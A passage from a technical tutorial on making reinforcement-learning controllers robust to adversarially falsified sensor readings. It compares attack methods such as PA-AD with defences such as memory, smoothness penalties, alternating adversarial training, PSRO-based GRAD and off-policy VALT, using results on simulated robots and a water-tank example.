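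The learned adversary was not always the strongest attack on defended controllers. One HalfCheetah controller scored 2,709 against it and 2,170 against Robust Sarsa. By the lemma, a perfect adversary would lower the score at least as much as Robust Sarsa did, so training must have missed a better attack. A good test should therefore include several kinds of attack.

Training a strong adversary can also take many attempts. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of training settings on Walker2d, and only one produced an adversary that brought the controller's score below 2,000. Most left the score between 4,000 and 4,500, about what the controller scores with true measurements. An engineer who trained one adversary with default settings could easily conclude that a fragile controller was robust.

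### Searching over actions

A learned adversary has to choose an error for every measurement, which is hard when the measurements are images. A typical Atari controller receives four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and chooses among at most 18 actions. Since a false observation does harm only by changing the controller's action, Sun and colleagues' method, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor-director), searches over changes of action and then works out which false observation would cause them.

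It splits the adversary in two. The director is a network that learns by reinforcement learning, with the controller's reward negated, which action to provoke in each state. The actor does not learn. For a controller with continuous commands, such as motor torques, it takes the director's target action â and uses a gradient attack to find the permitted ŝ that minimizes

‖π(ŝ) − â‖

The director can plan ahead, so it could learn to let the robot onto the bridge. In the simplest version, the actor needs only one FGSM step. *SAJA* (2025), which attacks teams of controllers, describes an actor that uses PGD instead.

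If the controller instead picks at random among a few actions, the director chooses a direction in which to shift the probabilities, and the actor pushes them as far as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues proved that at least one worst-case adversary always pushes to this limit, so the director can ignore smaller shifts. The proof assumes that the actor solves its problem exactly, but a single gradient step does not solve it exactly.

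On Pong, with an ε of 0.0002, PA-AD cut an undefended controller's score from 21 to −21, the lowest possible. The plain learned adversary, with the same number of training steps, only cut it to 20. On the simulated robots, PA-AD lowered the score to 160 on Hopper, 804 on Walker2d and −2,580 on Ant, all lower than the plain adversary did. It was weaker on HalfCheetah, at −356 compared with −660. PA-AD was also less sensitive to its settings, and about a fifth of the 216 combinations brought the Walker2d score below 2,000.

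PA-AD usually takes less compute than the plain learned adversary when a plant has many more measurements than actions. Training on the Ant took 3.8 hours instead of 4.9. When a plant has similar numbers of each, the actor's extra calculations can make PA-AD take slightly more compute, and when actions far outnumber measurements, the plain version is the better choice. PA-AD also needs the controller's weights, which engineers have when they train their own controller. The name PA-AD does not always refer to this method. *CIVA* (2026) uses it for the plain learned adversary, with pseudocode in which the attacker chooses the error directly, without an actor step.

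PA-AD also lowered some earlier estimates of worst-case performance. The best-defended Ant controller from the 2021 comparison had scored 3,765 under the strongest attack tried at the time, but it scored 220 under PA-AD.

### Training against a weak adversary

The usual argument for adversarial training assumes that the attack has found the worst input. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* explains that, for smooth functions, adjusting the network to reduce its loss on that input also lowers its worst-case loss. This is not guaranteed if the attack found only a mildly bad input.

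Zhang and colleagues compared the worst-case performance of controllers without memory after three kinds of training:

| Simulated robot | No defence | Trained on critic-guided attacks | Trained against a learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 291 | 976 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 733 | 2,213 |
| Ant | −872 | −672 | 33 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | 447 | 2,170 |

*Lowest average reward under six types of attack, from Zhang and colleagues (2021).*

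Training on critic-guided attacks lowered scores on Hopper and Walker2d but raised them by 200 points on the Ant and about 1,100 on HalfCheetah. Each score comes from one controller of middling robustness out of 21 training runs, so the smaller gaps may not mean much. Training against a learned adversary did best on all four robots. Those controllers trained for 5 million steps on every robot but the Ant, while the undefended ones trained for 2 million. However, the paper reports that longer training did not make ordinary controllers more robust to strong attacks.

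Training on critic-guided attacks would have looked like a success if the test had left out the learned adversary. Under the other five attacks, this training raised the lowest score from 794 to 1,219 on Hopper and from 1,336 to 1,713 on Walker2d. Early work was open to this mistake. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), for example, retrained a controller on FGSM errors and then evaluated it on the same kind of error.

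A poor critic probably doesn't fully explain why controllers trained under attack collapsed. The PPO controllers that collapsed in the group's 2020 tests had trained on attacks that minimized V(ŝ), the weak substitute described above. But Zhang and colleagues also tested DDPG, whose critic does estimate Q(s,a). Attacking half of the training steps still cut worst-case performance from 606 to 41 on Hopper, from 142 to 31 on Ant and from 92 to 39 on an inverted pendulum. It made little difference on the other two robots.

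Training on weak attacks can still help in some tasks. Sun and colleagues trained a controller for the Atari game BankHeist on attacks that made its preferred action less likely. Under the PA-AD attack with an ε of 1/255, it scored 704, compared with 436 for an undefended controller. With true measurements, it scored lower than the undefended controller, 948 compared with 1,228.

The tank illustrates one way training could backfire. Suppose the training adversary always exaggerates, reporting the level as b further from the mark than it is. The original controller overcorrects, and the level swings between +b/3 and −b/3. A controller can learn to cancel the exaggeration completely by subtracting b from the size of every reading and ignoring any reading smaller than b.

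Suppose water flows in at a steady d per step and a new adversary understates the level by b. The original controller lets the level settle at b + 2d. The retrained one subtracts b from a reading that is already b too low, so the level settles at 2b + 2d. With true measurements, the retrained controller lets the level settle at b + 2d instead of 2d. Whether Hopper failed in this way is unknown, but an attack that minimizes V(ŝ) also makes the plant look worse than it is.

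## Preparing the controller: memory and smoothness

A controller can fail against an adversary because its current reading doesn't contain enough information to choose a good action, or because its neural network responds erratically to small changes in the reading. Memory can help with missing information, and a smoothness penalty can help with an erratic network.

### What the controller faces

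The previous section held the controller fixed and trained an adversary against it. Zhang and colleagues also worked out the reverse case in 2021. Suppose the adversary follows a fixed rule ν(ŝ|s), the probability of showing ŝ when the true state is s. The controller then faces a partially observable Markov decision process in which ν supplies the observation probabilities. The best policy for such a process usually depends on the whole history

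hₜ = (ŝ₀, a₀, ŝ₁, a₁, …, ŝₜ)

because earlier readings and actions rule out some of the true states that could lie behind the present reading. If the pendulum's reading jumps in one step from a lean of 3° to the right to a lean of 1° to the left, and the pole can't swing that fast, at least one of the readings was false. A memoryless controller sees only the second one and pushes the cart left.

In the previous section's grid world, where the controller gets 1 for reaching the target and −1 for each trap, the adversary made the controller, a simple table of actions, hit a trap repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues held that adversary fixed and gave the problem to SARSOP, a program that solves small partially observable problems. It produced a controller with eight memory states. Each state specifies an action, and the next reading determines which state follows. This controller got close to the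 full reward. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of memory, because the solver was given the adversary's exact rule, whereas the original table was planned using only true positions. A new adversary trained against the eight-state controller might also reduce its reward more than the fixed one did.

In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) let both the controller and the adversary adapt. They computed near-optimal play for 12 decisions of the Atari game Freeway, starting from one of two screens that the adversary could make indistinguishable. The controller's value was 0.857 with no adversary. With an adversary, it was 0.759 when neither side had memory and 0.817 when both did, so memory recovered about three-fifths of the loss. But in a two-step game they constructed, giving both sides memory lowered the controller's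 value from 0.25 to 0, because the adversary could then base its false readings on the controller's first action.

### Why no policy is best everywhere

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues gave a three-state example small enough to check by hand. In each state, the controller can stay or move to the next state in the cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 1. It gets a reward of 1 for moving from state 1 or staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The adversary may report any state as any other. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 100.

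| Policy | Start in state 1 | Start in state 2 | Start in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for true readings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

*Value under the most harmful adversary, from Zhang and colleagues (2020).*

When the readings are true, the best policy moves on in state 1 and stays in the other two. The adversary can make every action of this policy wrong by reporting state 2 when the plant is in state 1, and state 1 otherwise. Against this adversary, acting at random does better, and staying with probability 0.9 does better still, with values between 61 and 66.

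An ordinary Markov decision process always has one policy that is best from every state, but here no memoryless policy is. The adversary can show any reading in states 2 and 3, so a memoryless policy gets 100 from both only if it stays on every reading. That policy gets nothing from state 1, where flipping a coin gets 50. Any memoryless policy that gets something from state 1 therefore gets less than 100 from state 2 or state 3.

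Zhang and colleagues left open whether memory would solve this, and Kaplowitz and colleagues proved that it doesn't. To earn any reward from state 1 when the readings are accurate, a controller must eventually move after an unbroken run of readings of state 1. If the plant is really in state 3, the adversary can produce the same run, and the controller then leaves a state where staying is rewarded.

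A best policy with memory exists for any set of starting probabilities. If the plant always starts in state 1, for instance, the controller can move on once and then stay for ever, which earns the full 100 without using the sensor. The same policy would earn nothing from state 3. Training episodes should therefore start from the conditions the plant will meet in operation.

### What memory cannot recover

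In the tank example from earlier sections, memory cannot help the controller detect a constant error in the only sensor, because the readings respond to the valve exactly as true readings would. A reading of b could mean that the level is at the mark and the sensor error is b, or that the level is b above the mark and the sensor is accurate.

Training can only teach the controller which case is more common, because it can't supply the missing information. If the training adversary always adds b to the measurement, the controller learns to subtract b, and when the sensor is accurate it holds the level b above the mark.

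*Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction* (2026) proves a similar limit for linear forecasting models with a constant bias. Some biases fit the observations equally well however long the record is, and only prior knowledge of the initial state can help to choose between them. In the tank example, if the starting level is known, the first reading reveals b. This works only while the error stays constant, since a later rise in the reading could mean either an inflow or a drifting sensor. A second sensor also helps, but if the two disagree, the controller cannot tell which one is wrong.

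With some plants, a controller can infer the sensor error from how the plant behaves. *Observability analysis and state estimation of lithium-ion batteries* (Zhao, Duncan and Howey, 2015) studies batteries whose voltage sensor has a constant error. In a capacitor, voltage rises in a straight line with charge, so an error in the voltage looks exactly like extra charge. In a lithium-ion battery the line is curved, so as current drains the battery, the voltage falls at a rate that depends on the true charge. An estimator can therefore work out the charge and the sensor error together. In tests on a real cell, a filter that treats the curve as locally straight could fail, while one that captures the curvature was much more accurate.

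The tank that drifts back towards its mark is another such plant, because a controller with memory could calculate b from the residual, which is 0.1b at every step. But a steady inflow of 0.1b would leave the same residual, so the calculation works only if the controller can rule out an inflow.

### Stacked readings and recurrent networks

The simplest way to add memory is to give the network a stack of the last m readings, dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) illustrates the weakness of this scheme with a maze in which the controller sees a cue early on and needs it later at a junction. Only two observations matter, but the longer the controller takes to reach the junction, the longer the stack must be to keep the cue.

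A recurrent network instead carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next and updates it with each reading. Zhang and colleagues used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which also learns how much of the old hidden state to keep. It had 64 units and was trained on sequences of up to 100 steps. Learning what to remember may matter less than having a memory at all. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) froze the recurrent part and trained only the layers that read from it. The frozen networks still retained information over hundreds of steps and performed competitively.

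The amount of memory a controller needs varies greatly between tasks. In *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026), a controller for the Unitree H1 humanoid robot scored 78 with one reading and 99 with eight, but with 16 its score was lower and varied widely between training runs. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) found that controllers given stacks of two or four steps performed poorly on most of eight navigation tasks that require gathering information. By contrast, *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022) reports that the best memoryless policy came within 20% of the best policy with memory on 60% of test problems, although in principle it can be arbitrarily worse.

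None of these comparisons included an adversary, so they are only a rough guide here. On the drifting tank, two readings and the action between them are enough to calculate a constant error. If the readings are also noisy, the controller has to average over many more. With memory, though, one false reading from the adversary can affect the controller's actions for as long as it stays in the stack or the hidden state.

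### What the value function should see

PPO's value function can be trained on true states instead of false readings, because a simulator knows the true state and the controller doesn't need the value function in operation. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2021 that training on true states gave worse results, but they gave no figures. They also changed the policy's input, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of changing the value function's input.

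Suppose the controller received the corrupted reading ŝ when the true state was s, chose action a and did well. Raising the policy's probability of a given s would change its response to a reading it never received.

Baisero and Amato explain that the true state is not enough for the value function when the controller has memory. Such a controller acts on its history, so the state alone does not determine what it will do next. Suppose the tank's level is at the mark and the sensor reads b too high. A controller that has detected the error leaves the valve alone, while one that hasn't is about to drain water. Their expected returns differ, but a value function that takes only the level as input must give both the same value. Training then gives too little credit for detecting the error.

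They proved that such a value function is generally ill-defined for a controller with memory. For a memoryless controller, it is well defined under mild assumptions but usually still biased. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) confirms that the bias also occurs in finite-length episodes.

Their remedy is to give the value function both the history and the true state:

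V(h) = average of V(h,s) over the true states s that fit the history h

The estimate is then unbiased, and training can still benefit from the simulator's knowledge. This version was the only one to learn two of the eight navigation tasks, while the version with true states alone was competitive on just one. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) extends the unbiasedness result to any extra signal that depends on the true state, as long as the history is also an input. Zhang and colleagues didn't include a value function of this kind in their comparison, but it looks like a better choice than one that uses true states alone.

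### From lost reward to a smoothness penalty

A controller whose actions barely change within the perturbation set should lose little to an adversary. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues turned this into a bound for memoryless controllers. It uses the total variation distance (TV), half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. TV is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. For every state,

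V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α × (largest TV between π(·|s′) and π(·|ŝ), over all states s′ and all ŝ in B(s′))

α = 2 × [1 + γ/(1−γ)²] × (largest possible size of a reward)

The proof treats the controller under attack as a second controller, which sees the true state s but acts according to π(·|ν(s)). An existing theorem limits how much the returns of two controllers can differ when their action probabilities are close. The 1 in the brackets accounts for reward lost in the current step, and the much larger second term accounts for the different states the plant reaches afterwards.

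The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, although no controller can lose more than 100. The bound therefore guarantees nothing unless the TV stays below about 0.005. It is mainly useful for showing what training should reduce, and it can be turned into a practical penalty in three steps.

1. TV is hard to compute for most distributions, but it is never more than √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the same two distributions.
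2. A PPO controller for a robot usually draws each motor command from a bell curve. The network sets its centre μ(s), and its width σ is the same in every state. For one motor, the divergence then reduces to (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))² / 2σ².
3. Nobody can check every state, so the penalty adds up the worst change at each state that the controller visits in training.

The result, summed over all motors, is

penalty = κ × sum over visited s of [largest value of (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))² / 2σ² for ŝ in B(s)]

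where the weight κ sets how much smoothness counts against reward. To find the largest change, Zhang and colleagues either calculated an upper limit that holds for the whole perturbation set or searched with a few noisy gradient steps. The upper limit is expensive to compute for an LSTM, so they used two gradient steps for controllers with memory.

The tank shows what smoothness can and can't do. Suppose the controller corrects a fraction k of the measured deviation. A reading that is off by b changes the command by kb, so the penalty favors a small k. Reducing k from 0.5 to 0.1 has these effects:

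| Quantity | k = 0.5 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Movement under alternating error ±b | 0.33b | 0.05b |
| Typical movement under noise of size σ | 0.58σ | 0.23σ |
| Movement under constant error b | b | b |
| Real deviation corrected per step | 50% | 10% |

Smoothness therefore helps only against errors that change quickly. A large enough penalty would make the controller stop responding to its sensors. On Hopper, the largest penalty weight that Zhang and colleagues tried in 2021 cut the reward with true measurements to 1,436, less than half an ordinary controller's.

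### The 2021 comparison

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues combined these measures with alternating training against a learned adversary. Each cell of this table gives the score with true measurements, followed by the worst-case score.

| Preparation | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PPO) | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| Penalty only | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
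| Memory only | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| Adversary only | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| Adversary and memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| Adversary, memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

*Average reward over 50 episodes. Worst-case performance is the lowest average under six types of attack. From Zhang and colleagues (2021).*

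Alternating training with a plain network failed on the Ant, scoring only 33 in the worst case. The smoothness penalty alone reached 2,511 at the same budget, so a much better score was possible. Zhang and colleagues suggest that smoothness matters more on robots with many measurements, and the Ant has 111. That can't be the whole explanation, because adding the penalty to the other two methods raised the worst-case score by 2,321 points on HalfCheetah but only 20 on Walker2d, and both robots have 17 measurements. The Ant and HalfCheetah also faced budgets at least twice as large as those for the other two robots, which may have made erratic responses more harmful.

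When the controller trained without an adversary, memory raised worst-case performance by at most 359 points and lowered it on HalfCheetah. With true measurements, the current reading already contains everything the controller needs, so it gains nothing in training by using earlier ones. In alternating training, memory raised worst-case performance by 248 to 1,006 points. It also raised the score with true measurements on every robot, perhaps because a controller that can check a reading against earlier ones has less need to discount its sensors.

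The full combination had the best worst-case performance on all four robots. On HalfCheetah, the worst-case score rose from −660 to 4,806, while the score with true measurements fell by 13%, from 7,117 to 6,157. The score with true measurements also fell by 14% on Walker2d and 6% on the Ant, but rose slightly on Hopper. With the penalty alone, it fell by almost half on HalfCheetah.

The worst-case figures are probably too high. On the fully prepared Walker2d and HalfCheetah controllers, Robust Sarsa again did more damage than the learned adversary. Sun and colleagues' later attack cut the Ant controller's figure from 3,765 to 220, as the previous section described. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that the early smoothness methods were not robust enough to stronger attacks. Small differences between rows mean little because each figure comes from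 a single controller.

The table also lacks a controller trained with memory and the penalty but no adversary. On the Ant and HalfCheetah, the penalty alone gave better worst-case performance than the adversary and memory together. We therefore can't rule out from the 2021 figures that a smooth controller with memory would have achieved much of the full combination's result without adversarial training.

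## Choosing the order in which the two are trained

Whenever the controller or the adversary changes, the other's training becomes partly out of date. The engineer therefore has to decide how long each side trains before the other responds, and which opponents it trains against.

### Alternating short updates

The 2021 method of Zhang and colleagues, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), switches sides after every batch of data:

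1. Start the controller and the adversary as random networks.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run the controller for a batch of steps while the adversary falsifies its observations, and store the false observations, actions and rewards.
3. Update the controller with PPO. Do steps 2 and 3 N₁ times.
4. Freeze the controller. Run a new batch, and store the true states, the added errors and the rewards with their signs reversed.
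5. Update the adversary with PPO. Do steps 4 and 5 N₂ times.
6. Go back to step 2 until training ends.

Zhang and colleagues set N₁ = N₂ = 1 throughout and never tuned either number. The table lists their other main settings for training with the adversary, memory and smoothness penalty combined.

| Robot | Training steps | Controller's learning rate | Adversary's learning rate | Entropy bonus | Penalty weight κ |
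|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 5 million | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Walker2d | 5 million | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 million | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Ant | 10 million | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.1 |

*Settings from Zhang and colleagues (2021). The learning rates are those of the policy networks, and the entropy bonus is the controller's.*

The entropy bonus rewards the controller for keeping its actions varied. It sometimes had to be larger than in ordinary training, because a controller under attack needs to explore more. The adversary's learning rate was tuned separately. Across all versions of the method, the chosen rate ranged from a fifth of the controller's rate to ten times that rate, so these experiments don't establish a general rule about which side should learn faster.

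The main drawback is the plant time required. A batch collected to train one side can't be used to train the other, so only half of all steps train the controller. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* reports that the method takes 10 million steps on the three smaller robots and 20 million on the Ant, counting both halves.

Zhang and colleagues report that training reliably converged, but progress was uneven. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, the Walker2d controller scored 1,744 after 40% of training, 739 after 60% and 3,239 at the end. The Hopper controller scored 3,181 after 80% of training but 2,244 at the end, and its score with true measurements also fell. It therefore makes sense to save controllers during training and test all of them. *UACER* (2025) describes how to measure this instability by testing robustness every five alternations and averaging the percentage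 drops from one test to the next.

### Why the two may never settle

Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players take turns learning the best reply to the other's current move. Paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, rock replaces scissors, and the sequence starts again. Neither player gets better at the game, even though each reply is correct.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. The controller and adversary play a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. So if the controller's average return at equilibrium is v, its equilibrium strategy will average at least v against every adversary that respects the limits, including those it did not face in training, and no other controller can guarantee more.

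The adversary can also leave the readings unchanged, so performance on clean readings is at least v too, though it may be far below an ordinary controller's. The guarantee doesn't cover errors outside the perturbation set.

Gradient updates can also miss an equilibrium by circling it. In a very simple game, the controller picks a number x to raise the product xy, and the adversary picks y to lower it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both update at once with step size η, then

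x′ = x + ηy and y′ = y − ηx, so x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

The pair moves away from the equilibrium at every step. With η = 0.1, it is about 145 times as far away after 1,000 steps as it was at the start. If the adversary instead updates after the controller, using the new x, the pair circles the equilibrium at a bounded distance but never reaches it. Real training is noisier and the players are neural networks, so this game shows only that correct updates on both sides are not enough to reach the equilibrium.

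One side can also win outright. If the adversary can make the controller fail within a few steps no matter what the controller does, all of the controller's actions earn about the same low reward, and it has almost nothing to learn from. This is especially a risk with false measurements because only the adversary can see the true state.

### Longer rounds and stored opponents

An engineer can let each side train for a long time instead of switching after each batch. Quick and colleagues call one such schedule an arms race. Controller n trains only against adversary n − 1, which trained only against controller n − 1. Each round lasted 250,000 steps, or about 80 PPO updates, compared with one update per round in ATLA.

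Training the two in turns gives each side time to find a strong reply to the other, but it doesn't preserve skills that the latest opponent doesn't test. In the wind-farm study, some controllers lost the ability to handle true measurements or random noise, and some relearned it later. The adversaries also lost skills, and later ones did less harm to a fixed, conventional controller than the first did. Training in turns still produced the most robust controller in that study.

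Quick and colleagues' second schedule stores every adversary, along with procedural noise, and picks one at random for each training episode. The number of training steps stays the same, but by round ten each opponent appears in only about a tenth of the episodes.

The water tank shows the difference. Suppose the adversary may add a constant error of up to b in either direction, and the controller learns a correction c, which it subtracts from every reading. With an error e, the level settles c − e above the target. If the penalty is the square of this deviation, the best correction is the average error in the training episodes. Each round below adds the most harmful adversary for the current controller to the stored collection, then retrains the controller. The collection also includes true measurements.

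| Round | New error | Arms race: correction | Worst deviation | Stored collection: correction | Worst deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +b | +b | 2b | b/2 | 1.5b |
| 2 | −b | −b | 2b | 0 | b |
| 3 | +b | +b | 2b | b/4 | 1.25b |
| 4 | −b | −b | 2b | 0 | b |
| 5 | +b | +b | 2b | b/6 | 1.17b |

Arms-race training never settles, and its controller keeps the level a distance b from the mark when the sensor is accurate. Training with the stored collection approaches the equilibrium correction, c = 0, at which no permitted error can move the level by more than b.

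Storing opponents works less well in rock-paper-scissors, because the best reply to any collection is a single move, which the next opponent can beat. Only the average over all the stored players approaches the equilibrium, so an engineer who keeps just the last controller loses the benefit. As the next section explains, a varied collection can also stop a controller from overfitting to one adversary.

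### Simultaneous self-play

In self-play, both sides learn at the same time from the same episodes. Each step on the plant supplies data to both, so self-play needs half the plant time of alternation, and it requires no stored collection. But each side has to learn against a changing opponent. In the wind-farm study, self-play appeared to settle with the adversary dominating the controller. Quick and colleagues doubt that any of their three schedules would converge, and they warn that results vary greatly between training runs.

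*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) reports similar trouble with several existing adversarial training methods, whose returns on four simulated tasks fluctuated or rose more slowly as the adversary grew stronger.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, propose a remedy for an adversary that learns faster than the controller. Their adversary pushes on the plant and leaves the measurements alone. Left unregulated, it can raise the controller's cost simply by pushing harder, and these large forces then dominate training. They replace the cost with a ratio:

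J = (total discounted cost) / (total discounted squared force)

The controller tries to lower J and the adversary to raise it. Doubling every force multiplies the denominator by four, so it pays only if the cost more than quadruples. In practice the two networks follow the gradient of ln J. For the adversary, writing C for the cost and W for the squared force, this is

∇C/C − ∇W/W

For the controller, only the first term remains. The controller still moves in the direction that lowers the ordinary cost, and only its step size changes. The controller and the adversary both update at every time step of the plant.

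Lee and Lee trained 20 controllers per method on two balancing tasks, then tested them against constant sideways forces. On a double pendulum with a force of 4, their controllers fell in 8% of episodes, compared with 54% to 100% for five rival methods. A sixth rival, training on random forces, had a higher cost than their method at every force level. On the easier single pendulum, the ratio didn't help. With no force, its average cost was 1.91, versus 0.59 for a conventional adversary that alternated with the controller in blocks of ten episodes. Lee and Lee offer no formal guarantee of robustness, and because the test forces were constant, the results don't measure the worst case.

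It is unclear whether the ratio would help against false measurements. The budget already stops a sensor adversary from enlarging its errors without limit. In the tank, doubling a constant error doubles the deviation and quadruples the squared penalty, so the ratio stays the same and the adversary gains nothing by using its full budget. It could then be too weak to train against. Slowing the adversary's learning or updating it less often would be simpler to try first.

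### Training against an equilibrium mixture

A stored collection gives equal weight to every opponent, including those that the controller already beats. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) choose the weights by solving a small game between the stored players:

1. Store at least one controller and one adversary. Run every pair and record the average rewards in a table.
2. Calculate the Nash equilibrium of this table, which gives a probability to each stored controller and each stored adversary.
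3. Train a new controller against adversaries drawn with those probabilities, and store it.
4. Train a new adversary against controllers drawn with those probabilities, and store it.
5. Fill in the missing entries of the table and go back to step 2. Stop when neither new player does better than the stored mixture.

Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors start with only rock. The best reply is paper, so each player adds it. With rock and paper available, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the next reply is scissors. Each player now has all three moves, the equilibrium gives each move a probability of 1/3, and the procedure stops. Weighting the available moves equally would have been slower, because the best reply to an even mixture of rock and paper is paper again.

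Filling in the table of results requires more testing. If each side starts with one player and adds one per round, the table has 121 entries after ten rounds, and each entry needs several test episodes. The procedure also returns a mixture of controllers rather than a single one. To get the equilibrium's guarantee, the plant's operator would have to draw a controller at random from the mixture for each run and hide the choice from the attacker.

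Liang and colleagues built GRAD (game-theoretic response approach for adversarial defense) on PSRO, with a rate-limited version of PA-AD as the adversary. They tested GRAD on five simulated robots: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. For each robot and method, they trained controllers from ten random seeds, reported the one with median robustness, and trained new adversaries from scratch to attack it.

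Under temporally coupled attacks on the observations, GRAD's average reward was 45% higher than the strongest baseline's. The baselines included alternating training against the same kind of rate-limited adversary, so the gain does not come only from training against the kind of attack used in the test. GRAD also performed about as well as the baselines when the measurements were not corrupted.

The gain was smaller when the limit applied to the average error over the last ten steps instead of the last error alone. Under the averaged limit, GRAD beat the better of two baselines by 5% on HalfCheetah, 36% on Humanoid, and about 19% on average across the five robots.

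Part of the advantage may come from longer training. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the three smaller robots and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, while the alternating baselines trained for 2 million or 10 million, depending on the task's difficulty. On a single V100 GPU, GRAD took about 20 hours for the smaller robots and 40 for Ant and Humanoid.

Liang and colleagues proved that GRAD converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, but only for tasks with a finite number of steps and a fixed number of discrete actions. The proof also assumes that every newly trained player performs within a set margin of the best possible response. Under this assumption, each round that hasn't reached an equilibrium must add a policy not already stored, and the process must end because the number of deterministic policies is finite.

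That number can be enormous. With two possible readings, two actions and ten steps, a controller with memory has 2²⁰⁴⁶ deterministic policies. The theorem does not cover the robots in the experiments, because their motor commands are continuous and PPO doesn't guarantee a near-best reply. The case for using GRAD on robots therefore depends on the test scores.

### Alternating without the extra plant time

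PPO needs fresh data from the current policy for each update and then discards it. Off-policy algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), can store old steps in a replay buffer and learn from them many times. SAC learns an estimate of Q(s,a) and rewards varied actions. It is poorly suited to alternating training because it changes the controller after every step, while a learned adversary has to be trained against a frozen controller.

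*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, published in June 2025, avoids a separate training run for the adversary. In a zero-sum game, the adversary's expected return is the controller's with the sign reversed, so one estimate of Q can serve both. The method is called virtual alternating training (VALT). Leaving out SAC's bonus for varied actions, its first version trains Q towards this target:

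r + γ × [κ × (lowest Q(s′, π(ŝ)) over permitted ŝ) + (1 − κ) × (average Q(s′, π(ŝ)) over random permitted ŝ)]

Here κ is the weight on the worst case, not the weight of the smoothness penalty, and it rises from 0 to 1 during training. The search for the most harmful ŝ takes two gradient steps. The search resembles the critic-guided attack described earlier, but VALT's critic assumes that later readings will be false too, so VALT's attacks can take later harm into account.

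During training, the first version runs the controller on the plant with random measurement errors and uses worst-case errors only in the updates, because searching for an attack at every step would take too long. A second version trains a network to produce each false reading with probability proportional to exp(−V/α), where V is the controller's expected return after receiving that reading. The most harmful readings are therefore the most likely, and a larger α spreads the probability more evenly.

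The table shows worst-case performance, with millions of plant steps in brackets.

| Robot | Alternating, PPO controller | Alternating, SAC controller | VALT, gradient version | VALT, network version | Smoothness penalty, no adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,806 (10) | 3,198 (5.5) | 3,212 (0.5) | 2,986 (0.5) | 2,947 (0.5) |
| HalfCheetah | 3,504 (10) | 1,823 (6) | 4,647 (1) | 3,584 (1) | 2,839 (5) |
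| Walker2d | 2,359 (10) | 1,343 (6.5) | 3,442 (1.5) | 4,981 (1.5) | 5,180 (1.5) |
| Ant | 2,408 (20) | −354 (13) | 1,487 (3) | 2,757 (3) | 3,196 (10) |

*Lowest average reward over 20 episodes under eight attacks, for the median of eight training runs. The last column gives the better of the PPO and SAC versions. From* Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness *(2025).*

VALT used between a seventh and a twentieth of the plant steps of alternating PPO, and on every robot at least one version had better worst-case performance. Much of this advantage comes from SAC, however. On Hopper, an SAC controller with no defence scored 2,979 in the worst case. The controllers in the second column are a fairer comparison because they also learned by SAC, and VALT still did much better than they did on three robots and about equally well on Hopper. But a smoothness penalty with no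 adversary beat both versions of VALT on Walker2d and Ant. VALT also lowers performance when the sensors are right. On HalfCheetah with true measurements, plain SAC scored 10,985 and VALT scored about 6,000.

The same experiments include a controller missing from the 2021 comparison, trained with memory and a smoothness penalty but no adversary. Its worst-case score with PPO was 1,528 on Hopper, 2,839 on HalfCheetah, 281 on Walker2d and 3,196 on Ant. Alternating training did better on the first three, though by a wide margin only on Walker2d, and worse on Ant. The adversary therefore seems to add some benefit beyond memory and the smoothness penalty, though not on every robot, and training with it took twice as many steps.

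### When to start, and how much to train each side

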